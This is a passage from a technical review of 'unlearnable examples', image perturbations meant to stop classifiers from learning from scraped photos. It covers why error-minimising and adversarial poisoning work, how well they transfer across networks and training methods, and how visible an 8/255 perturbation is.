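If the protector lowers the clean-trained surrogate's loss instead of raising it, every feature moves by +εy. At ε = 8/255, the weak weights grow from 0.020 to 0.051, and the trainer's margin on clean pictures rises from 1.48 to 3.42, so in this example the noise would help the trainer. Real error-minimising noise cuts ResNet-18's accuracy to roughly 20–25%, so it must harm the model in some other way.

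The usual explanation is shortcut learning. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a network quickly learning a signal that is easy to fit and using it instead of the picture's content. If the signal is complex, the network may learn the useful features of the content first.

Gradient descent makes this possible because it slows down once the loss is low. If a faint pattern already predicts the label, the gradient shrinks and the model learns little about ears or wheels. The averaging rule in the example doesn't slow down in this way. It would give the new pattern its own weight and leave the others unchanged. Huang and colleagues' method also updates the surrogate along with the noise, so its patterns need not resemble anything in natural pictures.

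Liu, Chen and Zhang found that the two kinds of noise differ in the cosine similarity between the gradient from perturbed images and the gradient from clean ones, measured during training on perturbed CIFAR-10. A cosine near 1 means that a step that helps on the perturbed images also helps on clean ones, and a cosine near 0 means that it makes almost no difference to them.

| Epoch | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial poisoning |
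|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.649 | 0.623 |
| 1 | −0.117 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.234 | 0.936 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.055 |
| 10 | −0.001 | −0.017 |

With error-minimising noise, training on the perturbed images stops improving accuracy on clean ones almost at once, as one would expect of a shortcut. With adversarial poisoning, training improves clean accuracy for about three epochs before it stops helping, which is consistent with the early peak in clean accuracy that other researchers found.

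The later cosine values are harder to explain with the wrong-class account. A network that is learning wrong associations should get worse on clean pictures, which would make the cosine negative, but in the first ten epochs it falls clearly below zero only once, to −0.166 in epoch 7. However, Liu, Chen and Zhang's noise was weaker than Fowl and colleagues' noise, so it may have taught fewer wrong associations.

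### Is the noise a linear shortcut?

In 2022 Yu and colleagues proposed that all these methods work by adding noise that gives the network a simple linear shortcut to the label. They had found that a linear classifier could sort the perturbations by class almost perfectly.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, repeated the test on more methods and found a counterexample in their own earlier autoregressive noise. Each value in that noise is a fixed weighted sum of previously generated neighbouring values, with a different set of weights for each class, so generating it requires no surrogate model or training. A linear classifier could fit only 39.58% of these perturbations, compared with 53.88% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The noise still reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.77%, so perturbations don't have to be linearly separable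 to be effective.

The noise is simple in another sense, because a small convolutional network can separate its classes perfectly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore suggest that simplicity may describe effective noise better than linear separability does.

The linear account has a further problem with error-maximising noise, because the trainer only has pictures with the noise added, never the noise alone. The table gives the share of the training data that a linear classifier could fit in two studies, along with the accuracy that Zhu and colleagues report for ResNet-18 on clean test pictures.

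| Training data | Noise alone, 2023 study | Perturbed pictures, 2023 study | Noise alone, Zhu and colleagues | Perturbed pictures, Zhu and colleagues | ResNet-18 on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 53.94% | – | 47.99% | 94.45% |
| Error-minimising | 100% | 100% | 99.32% | 99.37% | 24.17% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 100% | 62.40% | 86.53% | 56.96% | 11.21% |
| Autoregressive | 39.58% | 53.97% | 42.09% | 48.13% | 17.41% |

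The two studies report different linear separability for adversarial-poisoning noise on its own, probably because they fitted their linear classifiers differently. In both, adding the noise to images makes them only about 9 points easier to fit than clean ones. Error-minimising noise makes images perfectly or almost perfectly separable but does less damage to ResNet-18. Removing the linearly predictive patterns from the images also recovers little of the accuracy lost to adversarial poisoning.

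Zhu and colleagues make a related argument that a linear shortcut is not the whole cause of the damage from error-minimising noise, because a linear classifier should then suffer badly too. When they trained one on error-minimising images, its clean accuracy fell by only 7 points, from 39.13% to 32.09%. ResNet-18 trained on the same images lost 70 points.

Liu, Chen and Zhang tested for shortcuts by adding perturbations from the training set to unrelated clean test images and checking whether the trained network gave the label that belonged to the noise. It did so 99.52% of the time for autoregressive noise and 88.49% for NTGA. They also list error-minimising noise among the high-scoring methods, but not adversarial (error-maximising) poisoning. This is what one would expect if error-maximising noise mostly changes features of the particular image it was made for.

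### More linear networks, or less shared information?

Two papers from 2026 propose different general explanations. Liu, Chen and Zhang argue that unlearnable examples make a deep network behave more like a linear one, which limits the complexity of what it can learn. They test for linearity indirectly by attacking the trained network with FGSM, on the grounds that single-step attacks like this work best on nearly linear functions.

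In one test of adversarial poisoning, half of the training pictures were perturbed. An attack of size 1/255 reduced the network's accuracy from 89.79% to 41.16%. The same attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained on the clean half alone from 88.12% to 64.93%, so adding the perturbed pictures made the drop 25 points larger. This was the largest effect at that attack size among the eight methods compared. At 8/255 the difference was about one point, because the accuracy of both networks had fallen to around 10%.

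The wrong-class account predicts the same result, because a network that relies on faint, brittle features should be easy to fool with a small change, whether or not its decision function is nearly linear. The attack test therefore can't distinguish between the two accounts. Linearity also can't fully explain the failure on clean images, because an ordinary linear classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images gets about 39% accuracy, while networks trained on error-maximising noise do far worse.

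Zhu and colleagues instead use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. They estimate it between a network's internal features for a clean picture and its features for the perturbed version. Mutual information is hard to estimate for features with hundreds of dimensions, so they project the features onto 2,000 random pairs of directions, estimate it for each pair, and average the results.

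On this measure, clean CIFAR-10 scores 0.712, random noise 0.675, error-minimising noise 0.640 and adversarial poisoning 0.587. Zhu and colleagues' own method, designed to reduce mutual information, scores 0.497. Across methods, loss of information has a rank correlation of 0.78 with loss of accuracy, compared with 0.03 for the linear separability of the noise and 0.28 for that of the perturbed images.

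The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from these numbers. The 0.78 includes random noise, which the separability figures leave out. Recalculated from their table, it falls to 0.70 without random noise, and to 0.57 for the eight methods that remain when their own is also left out. Autoregressive noise loses more information than adversarial poisoning but does less damage.

Zhu and colleagues' theorem gives an upper limit on the network's error on clean data, and that limit rises as mutual information falls. A higher limit allows more errors but doesn't guarantee them.

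Their best evidence comes from modifying two existing methods with a term that lowers mutual information, then remeasuring accuracy. Error-minimising noise became much more effective, with accuracy falling from 24.17% to 15.62%. Adversarial poisoning had less room to improve, and accuracy fell from 11.21% to 10.01%.

Mutual information works better as a summary of the damage than as a cause. It is computed within each class and then averaged, so it can't show whether the network has attached the wrong class name to its features. The wrong-class account's central claim is that the network has done this, so the two explanations are compatible. For error-maximising noise, relabelling and the missing-cat experiment are stronger evidence because they directly test what the network learned from the noise.

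### The trained network still has useful features

If the noise mainly teaches wrong associations between features and labels, the features may be intact. In the worked example, all the damage is in the weights, so a trainer who recomputed them from one clean image of each class would recover the full margin of 1.479.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried the equivalent on real networks in their 2023 paper, using a technique called deep feature reweighting.

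1. Train a ResNet-18 on the perturbed pictures for 60 epochs and save a copy after each one.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's 512 internal features into scores for the ten classes.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to 5,000 clean, labelled pictures, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set.
4. Measure accuracy on clean test pictures and report the best of the saved copies.

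As a baseline they did the same with a network that had random weights and no training at all.

| What the frozen layers were trained on | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 35.97% |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 34.09% |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 39.56% |
| NTGA | 57.12% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 69.99% |

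Of the methods in this table, adversarial poisoning reduced ordinary accuracy the most, to 7.96%, but the model trained on it learned the most useful features. Choosing the best saved copy of each model by its test score inflates all the results slightly. This makes little difference for adversarial poisoning, because the features improved throughout training and the final copy also reached nearly 70%. With autoregressive noise, the useful features appeared early and later training damaged them.

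The noise in this test was class-targeted, so part of the recovery may come from the new last layer attaching "cat" to the features that the old one had attached to "aeroplane". Sandoval-Segura and colleagues give the broader reason that error-maximising noise consists of features that networks really use, so learning them is useful once the labels are right.

The result holds for other networks and datasets. Retraining the last layer gave 64.73% accuracy with a VGG-16 and 68.97% with a vision transformer, compared with 35.69% and 37.40% from random weights. It gave 87.06% on house numbers and 44.37% on CIFAR-100. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet it gave only 20.22%, but random weights gave 3.64%.

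A trainer wouldn't necessarily gain from this, because someone with 5,000 clean, labelled pictures could train on them directly. Fowl and colleagues reached 82.30% accuracy that way, while Liu, Chen and Zhang reached 68.78% with a different training routine. On CIFAR-10, the scraped pictures therefore add little or nothing to the clean ones. A company that only wants to deny competitors a working classifier can still count the protection as a success.

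The result is worse for someone who wants their pictures kept out of a model altogether. Low accuracy shows that the finished classifier gives wrong answers, but the network may still have learned from the pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that this undermines the privacy case for unlearnable data, and recommend retraining the last layer as a standard check on new methods. By that check, error-minimising noise protects better than error-maximising noise, although error-maximising noise usually lowers clean accuracy more.

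The difference matters most for face recognition, which matches people by internal features and doesn't use the last layer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues didn't test faces, but gradient alignment's weak result on them is consistent with their finding.

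## Do perturbations made on one network work against a different one?

The protector computes the perturbations once, using a surrogate network, and never sees the trainer's network. The perturbations therefore offer little protection unless they also work against networks that differ from the surrogate.

The trainer's model can differ from the surrogate in its architecture, training method and starting weights. Researchers have tested differences in architecture most thoroughly, but mostly between convolutional networks (which slide small filters across a picture) trained from scratch on small images. They have tested self-supervised training, vision transformers and pretrained weights far less, and in several of those tests the protection was much weaker.

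### Why noise might carry over

Networks trained on the same kind of pictures tend to learn some of the same features, including the brittle ones that error-maximising noise exploits. Their gradients should then point in partly similar directions. Let $g^A$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixel values, and $g^B$ the same for another network trained on clean pictures. One signed step of size ε on the surrogate changes the other network's loss by about

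$$\epsilon\sum_j \mathrm{sign}(g^A_j)\,g^B_j=(2p-1)\,\epsilon\sum_j|g^B_j|$$

Here $p$ is the share of pixel values on which the two gradients have the same sign, with each value weighted by the size of $g^B_j$. If $p$ is 0.5, the step has no effect on the other network. If $p$ is 0.6, it has a fifth of the effect of a step computed on that network.

Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks are close to perpendicular, so $p$ is probably not far above one half for a single image. Poisoning may need less agreement than this calculation suggests, because the noise acts during training rather than on a finished network. The trainer's network starts from random weights and trains on 5,000 perturbed CIFAR-10 images of each class, so it can learn a pattern that is faint in each image but consistent across the class.

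This also suggests that transfer could fail when the second network is so different that it can't use the pattern. For example, Zhu and colleagues' two-layer fully connected network lost almost no accuracy when it trained on data with noise made using a ResNet-18. Transfer could also fail if the training method doesn't connect the pattern with the label, or if the trainer starts from weights that already contain good features.

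### Five surrogates against five networks

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl and colleagues made adversarial poisons with five surrogates and trained five networks on each set. The figures are clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255.

| Surrogate | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 92.24% | 94.56% | 94.68% | 94.90% | 92.31% |
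| ResNet-18 | 10.98% | 6.25% | 7.03% | 7.16% | 6.11% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.86% | 9.71% | 11.44% | 10.64% | 6.82% |
| Plain convolutional network | 15.43% | 10.05% | 11.88% | 10.30% | 7.95% |
| MobileNetV2 | 21.66% | 12.42% | 14.84% | 15.95% | 9.60% |
| VGG19 | 20.88% | 18.53% | 21.48% | 23.77% | 17.59% |

The perturbations lowered the trainer's accuracy by at least 70 percentage points for every combination of surrogate and trained network. The choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of trained network, with average accuracy ranging from 7.5% for perturbations made on ResNet-18 to 20.5% for those made on VGG19.

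Matching the trainer's architecture didn't help the protector much. VGG19 reached 20.88% accuracy when trained on data with noise made using another VGG19, almost twice its accuracy with noise made using ResNet-18. A protector who knew the trainer would use VGG19 would still have done better with a ResNet-18 surrogate. MobileNetV2 also reached higher accuracy with its own noise than with noise from three of the other four surrogates. Fowl and colleagues don't explain why ResNet-18 is a better surrogate than the others.

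The grid covers only convolutional networks trained from random weights on 32-pixel images. On ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues used ResNet-18 both to make the perturbations and as the network trained on them, so that result doesn't test transfer between architectures. Their experiment on faces comes closer to testing it. They used another group's published face network to perturb photos of 50 people, then trained an Inception-ResNet on these photos and unaltered photos of 10,525 others. It recognised the protected people 8% of the time, compared with 86% without protection.

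### A surrogate trained to resist small changes

The perturbations almost completely failed to transfer when Fowl and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the surrogate. Networks trained on the perturbed data still reached accuracies between 77.70% (MobileNetV2) and 85.58% (VGG19), only 7 to 15 points lower than with clean data. The best surrogate in the grid was also a ResNet-18, so the difference came from how the surrogate was trained.

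As in the worked example with weak and strong features, a surrogate trained this way doesn't rely on brittle features. An attack on it changes sturdier features, but can't change them much within 8/255. The brittle features stay roughly as they were, under the correct labels, so an ordinary network can still learn from them.

Transfer between networks is a particular problem for error-maximising noise. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* makes error-minimising noise with an adversarially trained surrogate, and Liu, Chen and Zhang found that a ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise reached only 23.24% accuracy. Error-minimising noise adds a new signal that is easy to learn, so the surrogate and the trainer's network may not need to share the features they would learn from clean images.

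### Does a more transferable attack protect better?

In research on adversarial examples, "transfer" usually means that an image made to fool one trained network also fools another. A protector instead needs the noise to spoil the training of a new network. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared the two in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*. They trained a ResNet-18, a VGG-19, a MobileNet and a GoogLeNet on clean CIFAR-10 and counted how many perturbed training images each one misclassified. They then trained a new ResNet-18 on the perturbed images.

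| Attack | Images that fooled the four clean networks, on average | Clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 250 steps | 91.70% | 8.15% |
| Colour, spatial and additive changes combined | 91.13% | 80.00% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 80.26% | 11.59% |
| PGD with momentum, 250 steps | 38.12% | 12.36% |
| PGD with momentum, 10 steps | 33.63% | 25.27% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 17.34% | 61.84% |

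The combined attack, which gave almost no protection, fooled trained networks about as often as 250-step PGD. PGD with momentum fooled them less than half as often, but still reduced accuracy to 12.36% when used as a poison. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues concluded that stronger or more transferable attacks don't necessarily make better poisons.

Their figures support a narrower conclusion. Across all nine attacks they tested, the rank correlation between fooling other networks and lowering final accuracy is only 0.10 (calculated from their results). But the three attacks that fit the pattern worst recolour or distort the image and weren't bound by the usual 8/255 limit. Among the six that kept to the limit, the correlation is 0.94, though six is a small sample, and two of them used a ResNet-50 surrogate while the others used a ResNet-18. A protector working within that limit could still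 reasonably use transfer between clean networks as a quick first check.

More PGD steps didn't always make the poisoning more effective, though. If the trainer stops at the best moment, the model reaches 57.30% accuracy with 250-step PGD, compared with 45.02% with 100-step PGD.

### Learners that aren't deep networks

Feng and colleagues used DeepConfuse to make noise for the MNIST digits, with a small convolutional network as the surrogate, then trained a random forest of 300 decision trees and a support vector machine on the perturbed digits. Both did badly on clean digits, as did versions of the surrogate with twice or half as many channels. On CIFAR-10 and the two ImageNet classes, the noise also worked against VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks of several depths.

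Matching gradients can't explain why the noise also worked against a random forest, which has no layers and no gradient. A better explanation is that the noise contains a pattern that depends on the class. When Feng and colleagues gave their trained networks the noise alone, the networks gave the right label 73% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. A random forest can probably find such a pattern too. However, the noise limit on MNIST was about ten times the usual one, so the test doesn't show that a forest would pick up noise of 8/255 in colour photographs.

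### A linear surrogate

If the noise works by adding a pattern that almost any model can learn, the surrogate used to generate it may not need to be deep. Liu, Chen and Zhang tested this with perturbation-induced linearization (PIL), which uses a linear surrogate.

1. Train the linear classifier $f$ on the clean images.
2. Give each image $x$ with label $y$ a random starting perturbation δ within the budget.
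3. Take 30 signed gradient steps on δ, clipping to 8/255 each time, to lower

$$0.9\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(\delta),y\big)+0.1\,L_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\text{uniform}\big)$$

4. Publish $x-\delta$ with the correct label.

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on δ alone, so it makes δ look like class $y$ to the linear classifier. The second measures how far the classifier's prediction for the published image is from uniform across classes.

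PIL subtracts δ from each picture. Because the surrogate is a linear classifier, $f(x-\delta)=f(x)-f(\delta)$, so the higher its cat score for δ, the lower its cat score for the published cat picture. The noise is meant to make the label easy for a new network to learn, as error-minimising noise is, but it moves each picture away from its own class on the fixed surrogate, as error-maximising noise does.

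Liu, Chen and Zhang trained five architectures on the resulting images. The table gives each network's clean accuracy after training on PIL images, and the second column gives the range across the five networks after training on ordinary images.

| Dataset | Ordinary images, all five networks | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 95.22% to 95.95% | 15.94% | 18.19% | 9.12% | 11.57% | 28.48% |
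| CIFAR-10 | 89.54% to 93.51% | 12.77% | 20.32% | 15.22% | 17.70% | 14.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.57% to 75.22% | 2.11% | 1.18% | 1.40% | 1.23% | 0.99% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 36.04% to 76.98% | 2.26% | 2.26% | 1.36% | 3.14% | 2.20% |

On the two datasets with 100 classes, accuracy is close to the 1% that guessing would give. The noise was least effective against MobileNet-V2 on house numbers, where accuracy was 28.48%. These networks are all convolutional, but none resembles a linear classifier, and noise that took under a minute to make for CIFAR-10 worked against all of them. A deep surrogate isn't necessary for this kind of trainer. Liu, Chen and Zhang attribute the result to the noise making deep networks behave more like linear ones.

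### Training without labels

A trainer who suspects that the labelled images may have been poisoned can first train a network on the images without their labels. Contrastive learning does this by making two randomly altered copies of each image and training the network to give them similar internal features, while keeping the features of different images apart. The alterations include large crops, colour changes and conversion to grey, and are stronger than those in ordinary training. The trainer then freezes the network and fits a single linear layer to the labels.

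*Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) and *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) both tested label-based protection against SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training images | SimCLR accuracy, Wang, Zhu and Gao | SimCLR accuracy, Liu, Backes and Zhang |
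|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.3% | 91.18% |
| Error-minimising noise | 89.0% | 88.81% |
| GUE | 88.8% | – |
| NTGA | 86.9% | – |
| DeepConfuse | 86.1% | – |
| Adversarial poisoning, class-targeted | 48.4% | 75.33% |
| Adversarial poisoning, untargeted | 41.5% | – |
| SEP | 37.3% | – |
| Noise made with a contrastive surrogate | 38.7% | 38.70% |

Most of these methods do almost nothing against SimCLR, including three that try to solve the two-level problem. The methods that attack a fixed, cleanly trained surrogate do much better. This may be because their noise changes features that networks use to describe pictures, whereas a shortcut pattern is useful only to a network that is learning the labels.

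Wang, Zhu and Gao compared a trained network's features on clean and perturbed pictures. They measured how similar the features are for two altered copies of the same picture, and how evenly the features spread out. Across 16 methods, a larger difference between clean and perturbed pictures went with lower accuracy on clean pictures, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.88. When the difference is large, the linear layer learns to classify the features of perturbed pictures, and what it learns doesn't carry over to clean ones.

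The two groups' results for class-targeted adversarial poisoning differ by 27 points. Their results for clean images, error-minimising noise and contrastive noise are almost identical, so the difference probably comes from the perturbations each group made rather than how it tested them. In Liu, Backes and Zhang's tests, class-targeted noise cut an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 6.94%, while three other contrastive methods reached 75% to 77%. Supervised contrastive learning, which uses the labels, reached 60.62%, so ignoring the labels isn't the only thing that makes the noise less effective.

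Wang, Zhu and Gao's remedy is to use contrastive-style data augmentations when training the surrogate and generating the attack. With this change, SimCLR's accuracy under class-targeted adversarial poisoning fell from 48.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 20.1% on CIFAR-100.

A trainer can try several methods and keep the best model, so poisoning protects data only as well as it works against the most successful method. Liu, Backes and Zhang tested six training methods. With ordinary adversarial poisoning, the highest accuracy among the six was 76.66%. With their own noise, which they generated by alternating between a supervised and a contrastive surrogate, it was 41.72%.

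### Trainers who start from pretrained weights

Many people build classifiers by fine-tuning, which means taking a network already trained on a large dataset, usually ImageNet, and training it a little further on their own images. Two studies from 2026 test protection against this. Neither tests adversarial poisoning, so the closest evidence comes from GUE and NTGA, which also aim to raise the loss on clean images.

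Li, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of ImageNet-pretrained networks on perturbed CIFAR-10. In this table, each surrogate has the same architecture as the trainer's network.

| Pretrained network | Clean images | Error-minimising noise | GUE | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.10% | 61.82% | 23.17% | 14.40% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.48% | 57.54% | 71.42% | 14.82% |
| VGG-11 | 88.39% | 80.90% | 45.77% | 22.14% |
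| DenseNet-121 | 87.17% | 63.31% | 72.31% | 20.32% |

GUE had held a ResNet-50 trained from random weights to 12.97% accuracy, so pretraining raised the trainer's accuracy by 58 points. Li, Xu and colleagues also replaced the pretrained layers of a ResNet-18 with random ones, a few at a time. Accuracy on perturbed data fell as they replaced more layers, which suggests that the pretrained weights were responsible for the gain. A network that already recognises shapes and textures can connect them with the labels and needs the shortcut less.

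BAIT, their own method, gives each class its own noise, which is meant to outweigh the picture. The inner level trains the surrogate on correctly matched data, such as a cat picture with cat noise and the label "cat". The outer level adds ship noise to the cat picture and adjusts the noise until the surrogate predicts "ship". As training proceeds, the wrong class used as the target shifts from the one with the highest predicted probability to the one with the lowest. The protector then publishes ship pictures with ship noise and correct labels. Unlike error-maximising noise, this noise lowers the loss for its matching label.

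Pretraining the surrogate contributes little to BAIT's effectiveness. On CIFAR-100, the trainer's accuracy was 22.83% when BAIT used a randomly initialised surrogate and 20.77% when it used a pretrained one. Li, Xu and colleagues also gave the error-minimising method a pretrained surrogate, which lowered the trainer's accuracy only from 61.82% to 59.84%. BAIT still kept accuracy low when the trainer's ResNet-18 had been pretrained on different data, at 20.58% for CIFAR-100 and 9.75% for house numbers.

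There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. First, Li, Xu and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached only 84.10% on clean CIFAR-10, about ten points less than others get when training from random weights. A better fine-tuning routine might therefore give different results on perturbed data. Second, BAIT's noise is class-wise, and Liu, Backes and Zhang point out that a trainer can remove such noise by averaging the images in a class.

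In the same study, Li, Xu and colleagues made noise with a ResNet-18 and fine-tuned three pretrained vision transformers on images containing it. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and compare the patches with one another. The three models resisted the noise better than convolutional networks did. A transformer kept more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against one older error-minimising method, and one kept more than 80% on CIFAR-100 against GUE. BAIT did more damage than the other methods. Because the transformers were pretrained, the test doesn't show how much of their resistance comes from the architecture.

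Trainers often freeze part of the pretrained network, which makes protection even harder. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) took an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, which has four main blocks, froze different blocks, and trained the rest on perturbed CIFAR-10.

| Training images | No pretraining | Blocks 3 and 4 frozen | Blocks 1 and 2 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
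| Clean | 93.40% | 93.42% | 90.54% |
| Error-minimising noise | 18.47% | 43.15% | 64.93% |
| NTGA | 11.83% | 14.57% | 67.12% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.91% | 12.41% | 79.27% |

Freezing the early blocks counters the noise most effectively. Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute this to frequency. Natural pictures consist mostly of broad, smooth variation, and pretrained early layers respond mainly to that. The noise has relatively more fine detail, so the frozen layers pass on little of it. In the first two stages, the features of clean and perturbed pictures had a cosine similarity above 0.98. A network training from scratch instead amplifies the noise from layer to layer.

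This explanation may not apply as well to adversarial poisoning, which builds its noise to strongly affect a cleanly trained network. Its partial success against SimCLR also suggests this, but settling the question would require a direct test on pretrained networks.

Using a pretrained surrogate helps only if the protector guesses which weights the trainer will start from. Noise that Wang, Ni and colleagues made with one set of ImageNet weights held accuracy to about 28% when the trainer started from the same weights. When the trainer started from another set, accuracy rose to 45% or more. The noise transferred much less widely than in the 2021 grid, where changing the whole architecture made less difference.

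Their alternative adds a condition to the error-minimising method. While the surrogate trains on perturbed images, the correlations between channels in its early features must match those of a frozen pretrained network on the clean images. This is meant to produce noise that passes through early layers. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, ImageNet-pretrained networks with frozen early layers reached between 27.95% (DenseNet-121) and 42.17% (VGG-11) accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the best of the seven other methods, they reached between 37.02% and 50.70%, depending on the network.

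## How large must the perturbation be, and what does it cost in image quality?

A larger perturbation budget lets the protector disrupt training more, but it also makes the published image look worse. Li and colleagues list this trade-off among the main open problems of unlearnable data. Most researchers use a budget of 8/255, a choice based more on convention than on tests with viewers.

The usefulness of a protected image can mean how good it looks to people or whether its owner can still train a model on it. Perturbation does not affect the owner's training if the owner keeps the originals. A social media company that keeps its users' original photos can therefore use larger perturbations without harming its own models. Fowl and colleagues add that the company could protect only the thumbnail profile pictures, which anyone can scrape.

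An owner who has deleted the originals loses this advantage, and one who wants a partner to train on the pictures has to send clean copies. Li and colleagues describe a different method, ungeneralizable examples, meant to keep the data useful to only one authorised network. Error-maximising noise can also cause errors in software the owner wants to use. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' tests, cleanly trained networks misclassified about 92% of the pictures with the 250-step noise, so a photo-sorting tool might mislabel them too.

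### Measuring the change

Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is the simplest measure of image quality. It compares the full range of a pixel value with the typical size of the change, on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB):

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMS}}$$

RMS is the root mean square of the changes, measured in colour levels from 0 to 255. If every value changes by the full budget, the RMS equals the budget. A higher PSNR means the altered image is closer to the original.

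| Budget | Share of the pixel range | PSNR if every value moves by the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.8% | 42.1 dB |
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 30.1 dB |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 24.0 dB |

Each doubling of the perturbation budget lowers the worst-case peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) by 6 dB. Error-maximising noise should come close to the worst case because most of its values finish at the limit. Liu, Chen and Zhang measured a PSNR of 30.2 dB at 8/255 for two other methods, NTGA and their own linear-surrogate method, PIL. They also cite a rule of thumb that a picture counts as high quality if its PSNR is above 30 dB and its structural similarity is above 0.95. At 8/255, a perturbed picture only just passes the PSNR threshold.

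PSNR does not depend on how the changes are arranged. Brightening a whole picture by 8 levels gives the same PSNR as grain that pushes neighbouring pixels 8 levels in opposite directions, though the grain is easier to see. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of the two pictures, and equals 1 when the pictures are identical. NTGA and PIL have the same PSNR, but their SSIMs are 0.98 and 0.95 respectively. LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance, measures how far apart the two pictures' features are inside a trained network, and equals 0 when the pictures are identical.

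*Unlearnable Faces* reports all three measures for protected face photos. All four methods in the table kept the perturbation within 8/255. The paper introduces LPID, while TUE is an older method designed to transfer to other datasets and training methods.

| Method | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error-minimising noise | 39.3 dB | 0.953 | 0.073 |
| TUE | 36.5 dB | 0.907 | 0.165 |
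| Error-minimising noise | 32.9 dB | 0.912 | 0.104 |
| LPID | 32.7 dB | 0.917 | 0.161 |

The ranking of image quality depends on the measure used. TUE has a PSNR 3.6 dB higher than error-minimising noise, but a worse LPIPS score. Only the robust noise meets both criteria in the rule of thumb.

LPIPS can differ much more than this at a single budget. *VeilLens* (2026) compares ways of hiding private information in street photographs from AI models. Two of them stayed within 8/255, but one had 7.7 times the LPIPS of the other. *VeilLens* attributes this to the first changing 99.3% of the pixels and the second only 61.3%. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an LPIPS of 0.067 for its own attack at 8/255, compared with 0.006 for saving the picture as a near-lossless JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. LPIPS may overstate the visible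 damage from error-maximising noise, because it compares a trained network's features, which the noise is designed to disturb.

### Can people see a change of 8/255?

Many papers call 8/255 imperceptible, but few test it. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 measured perturbation size with a formula on pixel values. Of those 27, a fifth assumed without evidence that the formula matched human vision, half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

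The clearest test of whether people notice the noise is in Redgrave and Czajka (2025), *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them ten bird photographs in five versions, one clean and four with adversarial noise at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Participants judged whether each image had been altered. They did badly at the two lowest noise levels, spotted the noise more often than not at 4/255, and spotted it over 80% of the time at 8/255.

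The noise came from attacks on a trained ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121, so it resembles what adversarial poisoning adds to a picture. But it was easier to detect than it would be on a website, because participants knew what to look for, had seen examples of heavy and light noise, and saw the same bird several times.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower detection rates. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images and flagged 27.4% of the altered ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. In a second test, ten people viewed 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others.

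When viewers can compare the altered picture with the original, they notice much smaller changes. Sen and colleagues asked people to increase a perturbation step by step until they could just see a difference, and let them step back to the original. They kept the results of 42 attentive participants. Dividing their median totals by the number of colour values in a picture gives the typical change at that point:

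- about 2 levels for PGD noise on a photo of a macaw
- about 4 levels for single-step adversarial noise on a photo of a panda
- about 8.5 levels on the macaw when every value moved by the same amount towards mid-grey

A uniform shift of 8 levels is nearly invisible, but PGD noise of 2 levels was noticeable to someone flipping between the original and perturbed images.

People can notice a perturbation without finding it annoying. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared altered pictures with the originals side by side and scored each pair 1 if the pictures looked alike, 2 if the difference was perceptible but not annoying, and 3 if it was annoying. The average score stayed below 2 for perturbation budgets up to 8/255 and rose above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255.

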